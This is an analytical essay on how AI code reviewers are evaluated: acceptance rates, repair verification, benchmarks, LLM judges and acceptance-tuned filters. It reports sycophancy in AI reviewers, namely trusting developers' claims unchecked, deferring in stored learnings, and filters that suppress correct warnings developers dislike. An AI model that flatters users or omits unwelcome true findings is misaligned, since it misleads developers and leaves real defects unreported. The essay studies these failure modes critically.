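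But these categories rely on the developers being right. GPT-5.1 saw the comment and the reply but not the code. If the developer who wrote `pay` had answered the double-charge comment with "a timeout means the charge failed", the model would probably have classified the comment as describing a problem that did not exist. Some of the 7,570 supposed false alarms may be real defects, and nobody has checked how many.

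The 470 discussions in *Go Home Copilot* point to the same difficulty. *Go Home Copilot* classes the most active fifth of each project's developers as core developers. They defended the code as an intentional design decision in 29% of their discussions, compared with 17% for other developers, and called the suggestion incorrect in 11%, compared with 19%. Core developers know more about why the code is the way it is, and may also be more attached to it. The less active developers may have received more false alarms, or may have been more likely to mistake correct comments for false alarms.

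Developers can reject two kinds of comments at similar rates for different reasons. They rejected 56.2% of CodeRabbit's answered comments about how code functions and 56.7% of those about how easy it is to maintain. But they called 35% of the functional comments invalid, compared with 25% of the maintenance comments. The more common complaint about maintenance comments was that they conflicted with the developer's intentions or preferences. A better model might make fewer invalid comments, but avoiding these conflicts requires information about how a particular team likes to work. Such conflicts accounted for a growing share of rejections over the two years of the study.

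Lin and colleagues attributed 43% of the false alarms to a poor understanding of the system's overall design and another 43% to misreading the code under review. Only 10% came from not seeing how other files worked. Opening the file that contains `charge` would settle the question of the double charge, but opening another file would not have prevented most of CodeRabbit's false alarms.

### The pull of a ready-made fix

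A comment on GitHub can include replacement code that the code's author can apply with a click. In *Go Home Copilot*, developers accepted 75.5% of comments with such a suggestion and 64.6% of those without one. Including a suggestion was the strongest predictor of acceptance that the researchers found. The gap was even wider among comments about how the code functions (74% against 61%), so the subject of the comments doesn't fully explain it.

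Most other features of a comment made little difference. Accepted comments were shorter, averaging 617 characters against 807, but the researchers judged the practical effect negligible. Comments with no explanation had an acceptance rate of 84%, but nearly all of them concerned simple matters such as documentation, naming and layout, so the rate is not a reason to build reviewers that explain less.

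Even together, these features predicted acceptance poorly. If the researchers' statistical model received one accepted comment and one that developers had not accepted, it would give the accepted one the higher score only 58% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The model had no information about deadlines or the author's standing in the project. It also had no information about whether the comment was true. (Lin and colleagues had more success predicting rejections with small models trained on past replies, which a company could use to filter comments.)

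Sun and colleagues likewise found that developers were more likely to act on comments that were concise and contained code. They were also more likely to act when someone had asked for the review than when it started automatically. This is unsurprising, since a developer who asks for a review presumably means to read it.

A ready-made fix may make a comment clearer, but it also makes the comment easier to accept, even when the comment is wrong. A one-click suggestion can make a harmful change to the number of attempts, but preventing the double charge takes too much work to fit in one. Accepting a suggestion with a click is therefore weak evidence that the comment is right, whereas a developer who spends an afternoon on a repair has usually checked that the problem exists.

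### Resolved but not repaired

Suppose the author of `pay` does accept the double-charge comment, changes `charge` so that it can send an idempotency key, and rewrites the loop like this:

```
    for attempt in range(3):
        key = new_key()
        try:
            return charge(card, data2, key)
```

The author replies "fixed" and closes the thread. The comment is a success by either of those measures, and a model that compares the old and new code might well classify it as one too. But the payment company recognises a retry only if the key stays the same, and this code creates a new key for every attempt, so the customer can still pay twice.

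Alenezi argues that researchers should check each version of the code to see whether a problem is resolved, because later edits can undo a repair. In his example, a function that reads a quantity, such as the number of items in an order, should reject zero and negative numbers, but a reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The developer then makes four more revisions.

| Revision | What the developer does | Bad quantities still accepted | Has the commented line changed? | Does the function refuse −3? |
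|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Submits the original code | −3 and 0 | No | No |
| 1 | Reformats the line | −3 and 0 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Adds a check for negative numbers | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Moves the check to a helper function and includes zero | None | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Edits the helper, which lets zero through again | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The defect is absent only at revision 3. A tool that treats a changed line as a repair would mark the defect resolved at revision 1 and never check again. A tool that reruns the reviewer's example would mark it resolved at revision 2 and miss its return at revision 4. Testing −3, 0 and 7 on every revision gives the right answer each time. The 7 confirms that the function still accepts a valid quantity.

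Alenezi built 441 such histories from 12 kinds of defect and ran a full set of tests on each revision to check whether the defect was still present. It was present in 631 revisions, but the method based on changed lines counted 460 of these, or 72.9%, as resolved. The method also failed to recognise 41 real repairs because the developer had added new lines around the old one.

Alenezi wrote the histories to include traps, so the 72.9% doesn't estimate how often this happens on GitHub. Of the 631 revisions, 194 were cosmetic edits that this method was bound to get wrong. The rate would be lower in a project where developers rarely reformat code without fixing it. But the method resembles one in actual use. Asada and colleagues describe an AI reviewer, BitsAI-CR, whose makers estimate how often developers act on its comments using an "Outdated Rate" based on later code changes.

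Rerunning tests was much more reliable, though how much depended on the tests. The false resolution rate was 37% with only the reviewer's example. It fell to 11% with three tests, or to 13% when an AI agent wrote them from the comment and the original code alone. A policy that stopped testing after the first success caught none of the defects that came back. Some errors came from the comments themselves. Two independently written sets of tests disagreed about 92 of 1,284 revisions, mostly because the comment was unclear about what a full repair would involve.

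This matters more as AI takes over closing threads. GitHub Copilot can resolve comments automatically, but Alenezi notes that its method is not public. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 34% of the developers who answered questions about their use of AI for review said they used it to check whether authors had dealt with earlier comments. An AI could check this well if it ran tests, but if it only looks for a plausible edit, it may approve the new key inside the loop.

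### Approval without relief

Developers can also be pleased with AI review overall even when it does not solve the problem that led them to use it. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and analysed 2,590 survey responses from the summer of 2026. They do not name the company they studied, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research there as an intern.

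About 93% of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for their own reviews. 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, while 4% said it had made it worse. 68% said they had become faster, and 11% said they had become slower.

Newman and colleagues compared four measures of AI use and exposure with how hard respondents found it to keep pace with the volume of reviews. None was associated with less difficulty, though one might expect less if reviewers really are faster. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

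This does not show that AI review slows people down. Several interviewees started using it because they were overwhelmed, so a heavy workload may lead to AI use. AI review could also be saving them time that they then spend on a growing number of AI-written pull requests. But the survey does not support the idea that adopting AI review is enough to clear a backlog.

The survey did not measure defects, so the favourable view of quality is not evidence of fewer defects either. Among respondents to a question about AI comments, 54% said the comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. And 46% said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. These answers can be consistent with the 78%, since a reviewer can miss important defects and still be better than no help, but they make it hard to treat satisfaction as a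 measure of safety.

The response rate was also low. Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people and used responses from 9% of them, or 6% excluding partial responses. People with strong views about AI review, in either direction, may have been more likely to answer. The comparison between users and non-users is also weakened because the company had few non-users left.

### What a team can infer

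To get from an acceptance rate to precision, a team would have to know how many accepted comments were correct and how many rejected ones were:

precision = acceptance rate × share of accepted comments that are correct + rejection rate × share of rejected comments that are correct

Reviewers with the same acceptance rate can differ widely in precision, the share of their comments that are correct. Suppose developers accept 40% of a reviewer's comments and reject the rest. If they always judge correctly, the reviewer's precision is 40%. If 90% of the accepted comments and half of the rejected ones are correct, its precision is 66%. If developers are too trusting, so that only half of the accepted comments and none of the rejected ones are correct, its precision is 20%.

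A rejection is some evidence against a comment, because developers often know things about the code that the reviewer doesn't. The evidence is stronger if the developer gives a reason that others can check. An acceptance is some evidence in a comment's favour, especially if the developer reproduced the fault before fixing it. But developers also accept comments to avoid an argument, and some follow plausible advice that makes the code worse.

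Changes in one team's acceptance rate over time are more informative than comparisons between companies, provided the team keeps the same definition of acceptance. In the data from Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month for two years. The product probably improved, although developers may also have learned which comments deserved a reply. If a team's rate suddenly drops for one kind of comment, someone should read a sample of the rejected comments before switching that kind off, because they could be false alarms or correct warnings that nobody had time to act on.

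An acceptance rate doesn't count the defects that a reviewer misses. If the only comment on `pay` is the nitpick about `data2`, and the author accepts it, the rate for that pull request is 100% even if the reviewer missed a defect.

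## How many known defects AI reviewers find

Researchers measure what an AI reviewer misses by running it on code with a list of known defects and counting how many its comments identify. The best scores range from about a quarter to about two-thirds of the listed problems, largely because the lists differ.

### Where the list comes from

Many benchmarks list the problems that people pointed out when they first reviewed the code. This is realistic, but those people may have missed defects or commented mostly on style. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

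Suppose a colleague reviewed `pay` and commented only on the name `data2`. A benchmark based on that review would list the name as the problem. An AI reviewer that suggested `amount` would get full marks, while one that reported the double charge instead would score one miss and one false positive.

Researchers can also plant faults, for example by deleting the idempotency key from a correct version of `pay`, and see whether the reviewer notices. They then know exactly what is wrong and can produce as many cases as they like. But planted faults tend to be small and familiar, and the change around them contains little to distract the reviewer.

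Other lists consist of defects that developers fixed after merging the code, like the 1,000 kernel bugs in Gushchin's test of Sashiko. These defects are real, and each fix shows what was wrong. But such a list leaves out defects nobody has noticed yet, and it can be hard to tell which change introduced a defect.

None of these lists is complete, so a benchmark may count a correct comment as a false alarm because it concerns an unlisted defect. For example, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) lists one defect for each pull request. GPT-5.2's precision, the share of its comments that identified a listed defect, was only 3.6%, but a language model acting as judge rated 83.6% of the same comments useful. Incomplete lists affect recall less, because a correct comment about something else doesn't change whether the reviewer found the listed defect.

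### How CR-Bench-v2 works

That paper appeared in March 2026. In November, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, returned to the benchmark with more models and more judges. They had built it from SWE-Bench, a collection of 2,294 problem reports from open-source Python projects, each paired with the change that fixed the problem. The method works backwards from the fix:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the report and the fix, and decides whether a more careful review might have prevented the problem.
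2. The project's version history shows which pull requests last changed the lines that the fix altered.
3. The researchers keep the case only if those lines lead to a single pull request.
4. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short description of the defect and labels its type, impact and severity.

This left 584 cases. The published results cover 174 of them, all from a hand-checked part of SWE-Bench. In one case, a Django function that turns web addresses into links had to remove punctuation from the end of an address. It measured the address in one version of the text but cut it in a longer one, which left stray letters outside the link.

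Some of the 174 defects may have been impossible to find in the pull request. The first step's instructions count any incorrect behaviour that an earlier change introduced as preventable, whether or not a reviewer could have seen it. The second step can also trace a defect to the wrong pull request. In one published example, the pull request identified as the source of a database fault seems to have rewritten Django syntax across many files, and may have changed the faulty line without creating the fault. Such cases lower every reviewer's score. The fixes are public, though, so some models may have been trained on them, which could raise their scores.

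The projects had merged all 174 defects, so whoever reviewed the original code had let them through. Finding a third of them is therefore a better result for an AI reviewer than it sounds.

Pereira and colleagues use two measures. A judge labels each comment as a hit on the known defect, another valid suggestion, or noise.

known-defect detection rate = cases with at least one hit ÷ all cases

usefulness rate = (hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments

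Eight of the nine systems tested were four models, each run in two ways. In a single pass, the model read the changed lines once and wrote its comments. With self-reflection, it then received its own review and looked for bugs it had missed. None of these eight could run code or open other files. The ninth system was Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product whose underlying model is undisclosed. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judged every comment independently, and the table gives the averages.

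| Reviewer | Known defects found | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, self-reflection | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-reflection | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, single pass | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-reflection | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, self-reflection | 13.4% | 61.2% |
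| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

The two best reviewers found a larger share of the high-severity defects than of the medium-severity ones. With self-reflection, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium-severity ones, and GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%. The two smaller models showed no clear difference between the two levels.

### Useful comments and missed defects

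Gemini Code Assist found about 14 of the 174 known defects, although the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. Both can be true because a judge can call a comment a valid suggestion, as it might with the one about `data2`, even if the reviewer missed the known defect.

GPT-5.2 with self-reflection had a high detection rate, but it wrote about 1,600 comments on the 174 pull requests, or roughly nine on each. That is about 28 comments for every known defect it found. Many of the comments that didn't match a known defect may have been correct, but the pull request's author still has to read them.

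GPT-5-mini with self-reflection found as many defects as GPT-5.2, but its usefulness rate was 17 points lower. The size of this gap depended almost entirely on which model judged the comments. It was 2 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 11 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, all in GPT-5.2's favor.

The judge's instructions matter too. Pereira and colleagues gave each judge three different prompts for rating GPT-5.2's single-pass comments. The table shows the share that each judge considered useful.

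| Judge | "Balanced" prompt | "Strict" prompt | "Lenient" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 38% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 94% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78% | 41% | 15% |

The comments were identical, yet their usefulness rate ranged from 15% to 99%. Their detection rate ranged only from 22% to 31%.

The prompt names are misleading. The "balanced" prompt, used for the main results, set a generous standard by telling judges to label a comment as noise only if it felt really annoying or unhelpful. The "lenient" prompt told judges to be generous but didn't define a valid suggestion, which may be why it produced such low scores. The 78.0% for Gemini Code Assist also comes from the balanced prompt, so it shouldn't be read as the share of comments a developer would want to receive.

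### Two findings about self-reflection

The two CR-Bench papers disagree about whether self-reflection makes a reviewer noisier. The first *CR-Bench* paper reports that reviewers found more defects with self-reflection, but their comments were less useful. *CR-Bench-v2* reports that both measures improved for every model, and doesn't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge in both studies, so its ratings allow a fairly direct comparison.

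| Reviewer | Found, March | Useful, March | Found, November | Useful, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 83.6% | 26.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2, self-reflection | 32.8% | 66.1% | 32.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 74.3% | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-reflection | 27.6% | 47.7% | 28.2% | 78.5% |

Only the usefulness of the self-reflecting reviewers changed much, rising by 23 points for GPT-5.2 and 31 for GPT-5-mini.

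The judge's instructions could explain the difference. The March prompt, unlike the newer one, didn't reserve the noise label for annoying or unhelpful comments. A more generous judge should have raised the scores of single-pass reviews too, though the new wording might have helped only doubtful comments, which self-reflection may produce more often. But in the November tests of GPT-5.2, self-reflection scored higher than a single pass with all nine combinations of judge and prompt, including the strict prompt.

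It seems more likely that the self-reflecting reviewers wrote different comments the second time. In both studies, they were instructed to search mainly for missed bugs and to keep any doubtful ones. The November instructions also included a line against repeating issues they had already covered, which isn't in the prompt printed in March. Removing duplicates alone might not explain a rise of 31 points. Settling the question would require scoring both sets of comments with both judging prompts.

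In both papers, AI reviewers find more defects with self-reflection. But GPT-5.2's gain in November was only 3 to 6 points, depending on the judge, and could be due to chance. The papers don't establish whether the extra comments will be noise, so a team considering self-reflection would need to check them on its own code.

### Planted faults and real pull requests

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on planted faults and real pull requests. They made 100 synthetic samples by inserting 13 kinds of fault, such as a missing check or a password written into the code, into eight templates. They collected 50 bug-fix pull requests from well-known projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 score (precision and recall combined) on both sets, with 0.847 on the synthetic samples and 0.066 on the real pull requests. The other four models' scores fell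 at least as steeply, with GPT-5.4 mini going from 0.753 to 0.038.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests exaggerate what models can do. This is probably true, but the 0.066 is also a poor measure of performance on real code. A program made the list of bugs for the real pull requests by treating every passage that a bug fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may have been tidying. They don't mention reversing the fixes, so the models apparently reviewed the repaired code, where a good reviewer may have nothing to report.

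In a better test from the same paper, Kumar and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 other real pull requests from Code Review Bench, a benchmark from the company Martian for which people had prepared the list of problems. Haiku's F1 score was 0.364, more than five times its earlier 0.066, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.271. These scores are still far below those on planted faults, but much of the drop to 0.066 seems to have come from the list of problems used in the earlier test.

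Kumar and colleagues also found that Haiku's F1 score fell from 0.657 on changes of under 10 lines to 0.043 on those of more than 150, and they recommend splitting up large changes. But no synthetic sample was longer than 40 lines, so every change above 50 lines came from the real set with its doubtful list. The data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the list. (The researchers are connected with VibeOps, which makes a code review product.)

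### Lists based on human reviews

*SWR-Bench* includes 500 pull requests that needed changes and 500 clean ones, in which any comment counts as a false positive. This penalises reviewers that comment on every pull request. The best combination of tool and model, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an F1 of only 0.194, with a precision of 17% and a recall of 23%. It did better on problems that affected how the code behaved, finding 41% of them.

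The researchers removed pull requests from the clean set if later fixes showed that they had contained a bug. But if nobody had noticed the double charge in `pay`, the function could still have been in the clean set, and a correct warning about it would have counted as a false positive.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, c-CRAB, turns 234 human review comments into automated tests instead of comparing the wording of comments. An AI coding agent revises the code according to the AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer gets credit if the revised code passes the test. Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. Together, the four tools passed 41.5%.

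These tests can be too narrow. In one pull request, a human reviewer worried that a 200-character limit was too short and asked for a type of field with no fixed limit. Claude Code raised the same concern but suggested looking at a similar field with a limit of 400. The test accepted only the human's solution, so Claude Code got no credit. About 82% of the tests, like this one, inspect the text of the code. On the other 42, which run the code, Codex and Claude Code passed 16 each, though Codex wrote only a quarter as many comments. Codex's last place is therefore a poor measure of its ability to find faults in how code behaves.

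Two of the researchers also read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful, so many useful comments had earned no credit. Human reviewers score 100% on c-CRAB only because the list consists of their own comments. The people who approved the pull requests in CR-Bench would score close to zero on that benchmark. c-CRAB measures whether a tool finds the problems that human reviewers noticed, while CR-Bench measures whether it finds the ones they missed.

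*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether models can follow a review through several rounds. Its benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 tasks, each of which includes the discussion so far. The model has to list the defects and say whether each is new, still open, resolved or back again. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1, 0.551, with a recall of 63%. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.542. These scores are probably higher than on other benchmarks because the discussion often already mentions the defect. The benchmark also includes only cases that a language model labelled consistently three times, which may have removed the hardest ones.

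Four programmers classified the causes of the models' errors on MCR-Bench. They attributed 27.8% of the false positives to "over-reviewing", which meant presenting suggestions or speculation as defects. Another 32.5% arose when a model lost track of the code's history and reported a defect that the author had already fixed.

The programmers attributed 6.5% of the misses to sycophancy, meaning that the model had trusted a developer's claim without checking the code. In another 15.2%, the model had assumed that a partial fix was complete, as it might if a developer added an idempotency key to `pay` but generated a new one for each attempt. Some of these cases may also involve deference, since Zheng and colleagues list misplaced trust in developers' replies among the causes. Because nobody varied the developers' messages, these percentages reflect how the programmers interpreted the errors and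 don't measure the effect of flattery.

### Martian's two rankings

Martian's Code Review Bench ranks AI code review products with two tests. The offline test compares their comments with a prepared list of problems in 50 pull requests. The online test uses public pull requests and counts a comment as useful if the developer acts on it.

A product can do much better on one test than on the other. CodeRabbit reports that it came first of ten products in the online ranking for January and February 2026. In the offline ranking, Kumar and colleagues placed it just behind Claude Haiku 4.5, which came ninth. Developers may like CodeRabbit's comments even though it finds fewer of the listed problems, but the rankings may also cover different versions of the product. Qodo, which sells a competing reviewer, points out in *AI code review benchmarks* that the products in the online test also work on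 different sets of projects.

Some products score much higher than the models in CR-Bench-v2. CodeAnt AI's *AI Code Review*, from another vendor, reproduces a Martian leaderboard on which Cubic Dev has 69% recall and 30% precision, and Qodo's extended version has 66% recall and 62% precision. If these are offline scores, the best products find about two-thirds of the listed problems. They may not find as many of the defects in CR-Bench, which human reviewers let through.

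### How far judges agree with experts

For most of these scores, a language model decides whether a comment matches a listed problem. Researchers check such judges against people, often using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Models are fairly good at this matching task. In *SWR-Bench*, kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 across pairs of human experts, pairs of models, and expert-model pairs. Zheng and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Their chosen judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 0.73 for agreement with human developers, while BLEU, an older measure that counts shared words and phrases, scored only 0.27.

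Models are worse at judging a review's overall quality. When experts in *SWR-Bench* chose the better of two reviews, their agreement with one another ranged from 0.56 to 0.63. Their agreement with a model that gave each review a quality score was only 0.31 to 0.45. When the same model instead chose the review with more hits and fewer false positives, it agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with one another.

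For *CR-Bench-v2*, three experts labelled 60 of GPT-5.2's comments as hits, valid suggestions or noise. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 71.7% of them, and most of its errors were hits that it labelled as valid suggestions. This could make the measured detection rates slightly too low.

Pereira and colleagues also tested whether the model could replace an expert as a judge. The test compares how well the model and each expert agree with the other experts, and gives the model a bonus because it is cheaper. With a bonus of 0.2 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, the results didn't justify replacing any of the three experts. With a bonus of 0.3, they justified replacing two. The case for using the model therefore rests partly on cost, and the test covered only one model and one reviewer's comments.

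For this reason, detection rates are more trustworthy than usefulness rates. Whether a comment describes a particular defect is a narrower question than whether the comment is worth reading, and experts often disagree about the second. A team comparing two reviewers should at least use the same judge and instructions for both.

### Which models these figures describe

The table gives the recall of the system with the best main score on each benchmark. For Martian's offline test, it shows the better of the two models Kumar and colleagues ran.

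| Benchmark | System | Source of the list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2 | GPT-5-mini with self-reflection | Defects that developers fixed later | 34% |
| c-CRAB | Claude Code, as of early 2026 | Human comments | 32% |
| SWR-Bench | PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human comments | 23% |
| MCR-Bench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Human comments, with the discussion supplied | 63% |
| Martian, offline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Problems that people selected | 41% |

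Developers have since released several generations of models. Even CR-Bench-v2, published in November 2026, tested no model known to have been released in September or later, although Gemini Code Assist may have been running on one that recent.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 53% of the wrong changes in the Django study by Shen and colleagues. The study counted a rejection even if the model had not identified the right defect. Opus also had access to the whole project, while the reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 saw only the changed lines, so the higher figure may be due as much to this access as to a better model.

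## Whether rewarding acceptance produces flattery

Companies that sell AI reviewers want developers to act on the comments, so many of them measure how often this happens and adjust the product to raise the figure. There is an argument that this will eventually make a reviewer flatter people:

1. Companies select, tune or filter their reviewers by how developers respond to comments.
2. Those responses depend partly on whether a comment is correct, but also on how much work it asks for, how it is worded, and whether it fits what the developer already believes.
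3. The harder a company pushes to improve the responses, the more it favours comments that are easy to accept over comments that are correct and important.

If all of this is true, the reviewer will start leaving out true findings that developers don't want to hear. This could happen even if preference training hasn't taught the model to please people, because a filter that deletes unpopular comments would have the same effect. Sending the same code with a neutral message and then a confident one wouldn't expose the problem, since the finding would be missing both times. The omission would still be flattery, because it would make the review too favourable in response to what developers want.

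### How companies use developers' responses

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used to improve its code reviewer, Bugbot, entirely through offline experiments, according to Zhao in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. The company tested each change and released it if it raised the resolution rate, which is the share of reported bugs that developers have fixed by the time they merge, as judged by a language model. That rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78% in the spring of 2026.

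Zhao treats the unresolved 48% of the earlier reports as false positives. But if the developer who wrote `pay` had merged it unchanged, a correct warning about the double charge would also have been counted as a false positive.

Tuning of this kind can also remove true findings for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone. Cursor's *Building a better Bugbot* describes an early technique in which the system reviewed the same change several times, with the parts of the diff in a different order each time, and kept only the issues that turned up in several passes. Suppose a team runs five independent passes and keeps the issues found in at least three. A problem that the model notices in 80% of passes will survive 94% of the time. If the model notices the double charge in only 30% of passes, that warning will survive 16% of the time, although there is an 83% chance that it turns up in at least one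 pass. Voting removes stray false alarms, but it also removes warnings about defects that are hard to see, and the resolution rate doesn't measure that loss.

In April 2026, Cursor added a feature that lets Bugbot learn rules from each project. Bugbot draws the rules from thumbs-down reactions, replies explaining what was wrong with a comment, and human reviewers' comments about things it missed. It tests a candidate rule on new pull requests, activates it if enough evidence accumulates, and can switch it off if developers respond badly. More than 110,000 repositories had turned the feature on by the time of Zhao's post. The reviewers' comments about missed problems should push Bugbot to report more, but only the kinds of problem that people notice.

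CodeRabbit stores developers' preferences as short notes called learnings. In an example from its documentation, the reviewer recommends nested error handling in some login code, and a developer replies that this makes faults harder to trace. The reviewer answers "You're absolutely right about the debugging benefits" and records a preference for a simpler style. That developer had a good reason, but the developer who wrote `pay` might wrongly reply, "We don't need idempotency keys, because a timeout means the charge failed." If CodeRabbit stored this as a learning, it would at first apply only to that pull request. After the merge, reviews of the organisation's other private projects could by default use it too, without anyone having to approve it. Administrators can impose a waiting period of up to 30 days, but the learning takes effect at the end unless someone rejects it.

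One developer's mistake could therefore suppress correct warnings in code that developer has never seen. But the learning is recorded with its author and pull request, so someone can find and delete it more easily than a preference a model acquired in training.

Anthropic uses a simpler signal. After each merge, it counts the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to its reviewer's comments and uses the counts for tuning. CodeRabbit argues that thumbs are too crude and that a reviewer needs explanations. Teams also adjust AI review themselves. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 25% of developers said they put human feedback from past reviews into the AI reviewer's instructions or context, and 11% had scaled back AI review because developers disliked it.

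Rewarding acceptance is common but not universal. GitHub's documentation for Copilot has warned that it may repeat a comment that a developer has already dismissed or voted down, which would irritate the developer rather than flatter them. Some AI developers train a reviewer on known bugs instead of on reactions. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model rewarded for matching a list of bugs that programmers had later fixed. One of these was a deadlock, where a program hangs because it is waiting for something it has itself locked. The model gets credit for reporting the deadlock whether or not the code's author would have been pleased.

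Users still influenced this model. Early versions raised too many false alarms when coworkers tried them, so Feng and colleagues changed their target to put more emphasis on precision. But the final reward was half the precision plus the recall, so leaving out a true finding still lowered the model's reward.

### Filters that predict a developer's reaction

A company can also leave the reviewer unchanged and delete the comments that developers seem likely to reject. Greptile, another maker of AI reviewers, did this after customers complained that its product wrote too much. Choi (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Shut Up*, reports that instructions to write fewer nitpicks also produced fewer critical comments, and that a model's ratings of its own comments' severity were nearly random. Comparing new comments with past ones worked. The system converts each new comment into a list of numbers that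 represents its meaning, and blocks it if it is close enough to at least three comments that the team's developers had voted down, unless it is equally close to at least three popular ones. All other comments pass.

Within two weeks, the share of comments that developers addressed rose from 19% to over 55%. Choi had found only 2% of the earlier comments plainly incorrect, so the filter must have worked mostly by deleting correct ones. Most of these were probably trivial. However, Choi defines a nitpick as a comment that is technically true but that the developer doesn't care about, and a dismissed warning about double charges also fits that definition. We also can't tell from the new rate how many useful comments survived. For every 100 original comments, the rate would be about 55% if the filter kept 35, including all 19 that developers would address, or if it kept 20, including only 11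 of those 19.

Greptile has a safeguard against the worst version of this. According to Greptile's *Reducing Nitpicks*, the system suppresses a type of comment once a team has ignored it three times, unless it concerns a critical bug. The types it never suppresses include security vulnerabilities, memory leaks and infinite loops. Concurrency errors and repeated payments are not on the published list, although the system might well class a double charge as critical. It seems the system would never suppress the false comment that `pay` loops forever, because infinite loops are on the list.

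Atlassian trained a model to filter comments from its AI code reviewer, RovoDev. The model learned from more than 53,000 comments, each labeled by whether the code's author later changed the line it addressed. It estimates how likely a new comment is to lead to such a change, and RovoDev hides comments that score below a threshold. With the filter, 40% to 45% of comments led to changes, close to the 45% Atlassian measured for its human reviewers, and the company reports that coverage stayed similar.

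Atlassian's filter receives only the text of the comment, not the code, so it can't check whether the comment is true. It can only learn which subjects and phrasings tend to precede an edit. These patterns may well be related to correctness, since a model may write vaguely when it is guessing. But the filter will give much the same score to true and false warnings on the same subject if both are worded confidently.

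Lin and colleagues built a similar filter from replies to CodeRabbit's comments and propose placing it between the reviewer and the developer. They trained small language models on about 30,800 comments and tested them on 297 hand-labelled ones. Given both the comment and the code change, the best model caught 87% of the comments that developers had rejected, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected, for an F1 score of 76%. Given only the comment, the same model had an F1 score of about 74%, so its predictions depended mostly on the comment.

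An F1 of 76% is also only slightly better than flagging every comment would achieve. Developers rejected about 56% of the comments in the full dataset, and at that rate a filter that flagged them all would score 72%. The table shows how the best model would classify 1,000 comments if its precision and recall stayed the same.

| | Before the gate | After the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | about 280 |
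| Rejected by developers | 563 | about 73 |
| Accepted or discussed | 437 | about 207 |
| Share not rejected | 44% | 74% |

The developers would see a much more agreeable reviewer, but they would lose about 230 of the 437 comments they had found worth accepting or discussing. A more cautious setting would delete fewer of these but let through more unwanted comments. Whether the gate filters out nuisances or produces flattery depends on which kinds of comment it deletes, which Lin and colleagues don't report.

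### An invented filter

An example with invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer posts 100 comments. Sixty of them suggest a better name and include a ready-made fix. Developers accept 80% of these, and each accepted one saves later readers a few minutes, worth $3. The other 40 are concurrency warnings. Developers accept 30% of these, or 12, of which 10 are correct. Each of those 10 has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a batch of double charges that would cost $5,000 to fix. Checking a name costs $1 of a developer's time, and checking a warning costs $20.

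One filter keeps only the kinds of comment that developers accept more than half the time, so it deletes all the warnings. A second filter, which nobody could build, predicts every reaction perfectly and deletes exactly the comments that developers would reject.

| | No filter | Filter by kind | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Comments accepted | 60 | 48 | 60 |
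| Acceptance rate | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected loss avoided, including readers' time | $5,144 | $144 | $5,144 |
| Cost of checking comments | $860 | $60 | $288 |
| Net benefit | $4,284 | $84 | $4,856 |

The filter by kind raises acceptance by 20 percentage points, but the warnings it keeps prevent 97% less loss. The perfect filter removes only warnings that readers would have ignored, so it doesn't reduce the loss avoided. The danger in this example therefore comes from predicting acceptance badly. Real filters are far from perfect, and they predict acceptance from the same rough features as the filter by kind, such as subject and wording.

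Even the perfect filter may remove some correct warnings among the 28 that were rejected. The colleague who approves the change then has no chance to see those warnings and disagree with the author.

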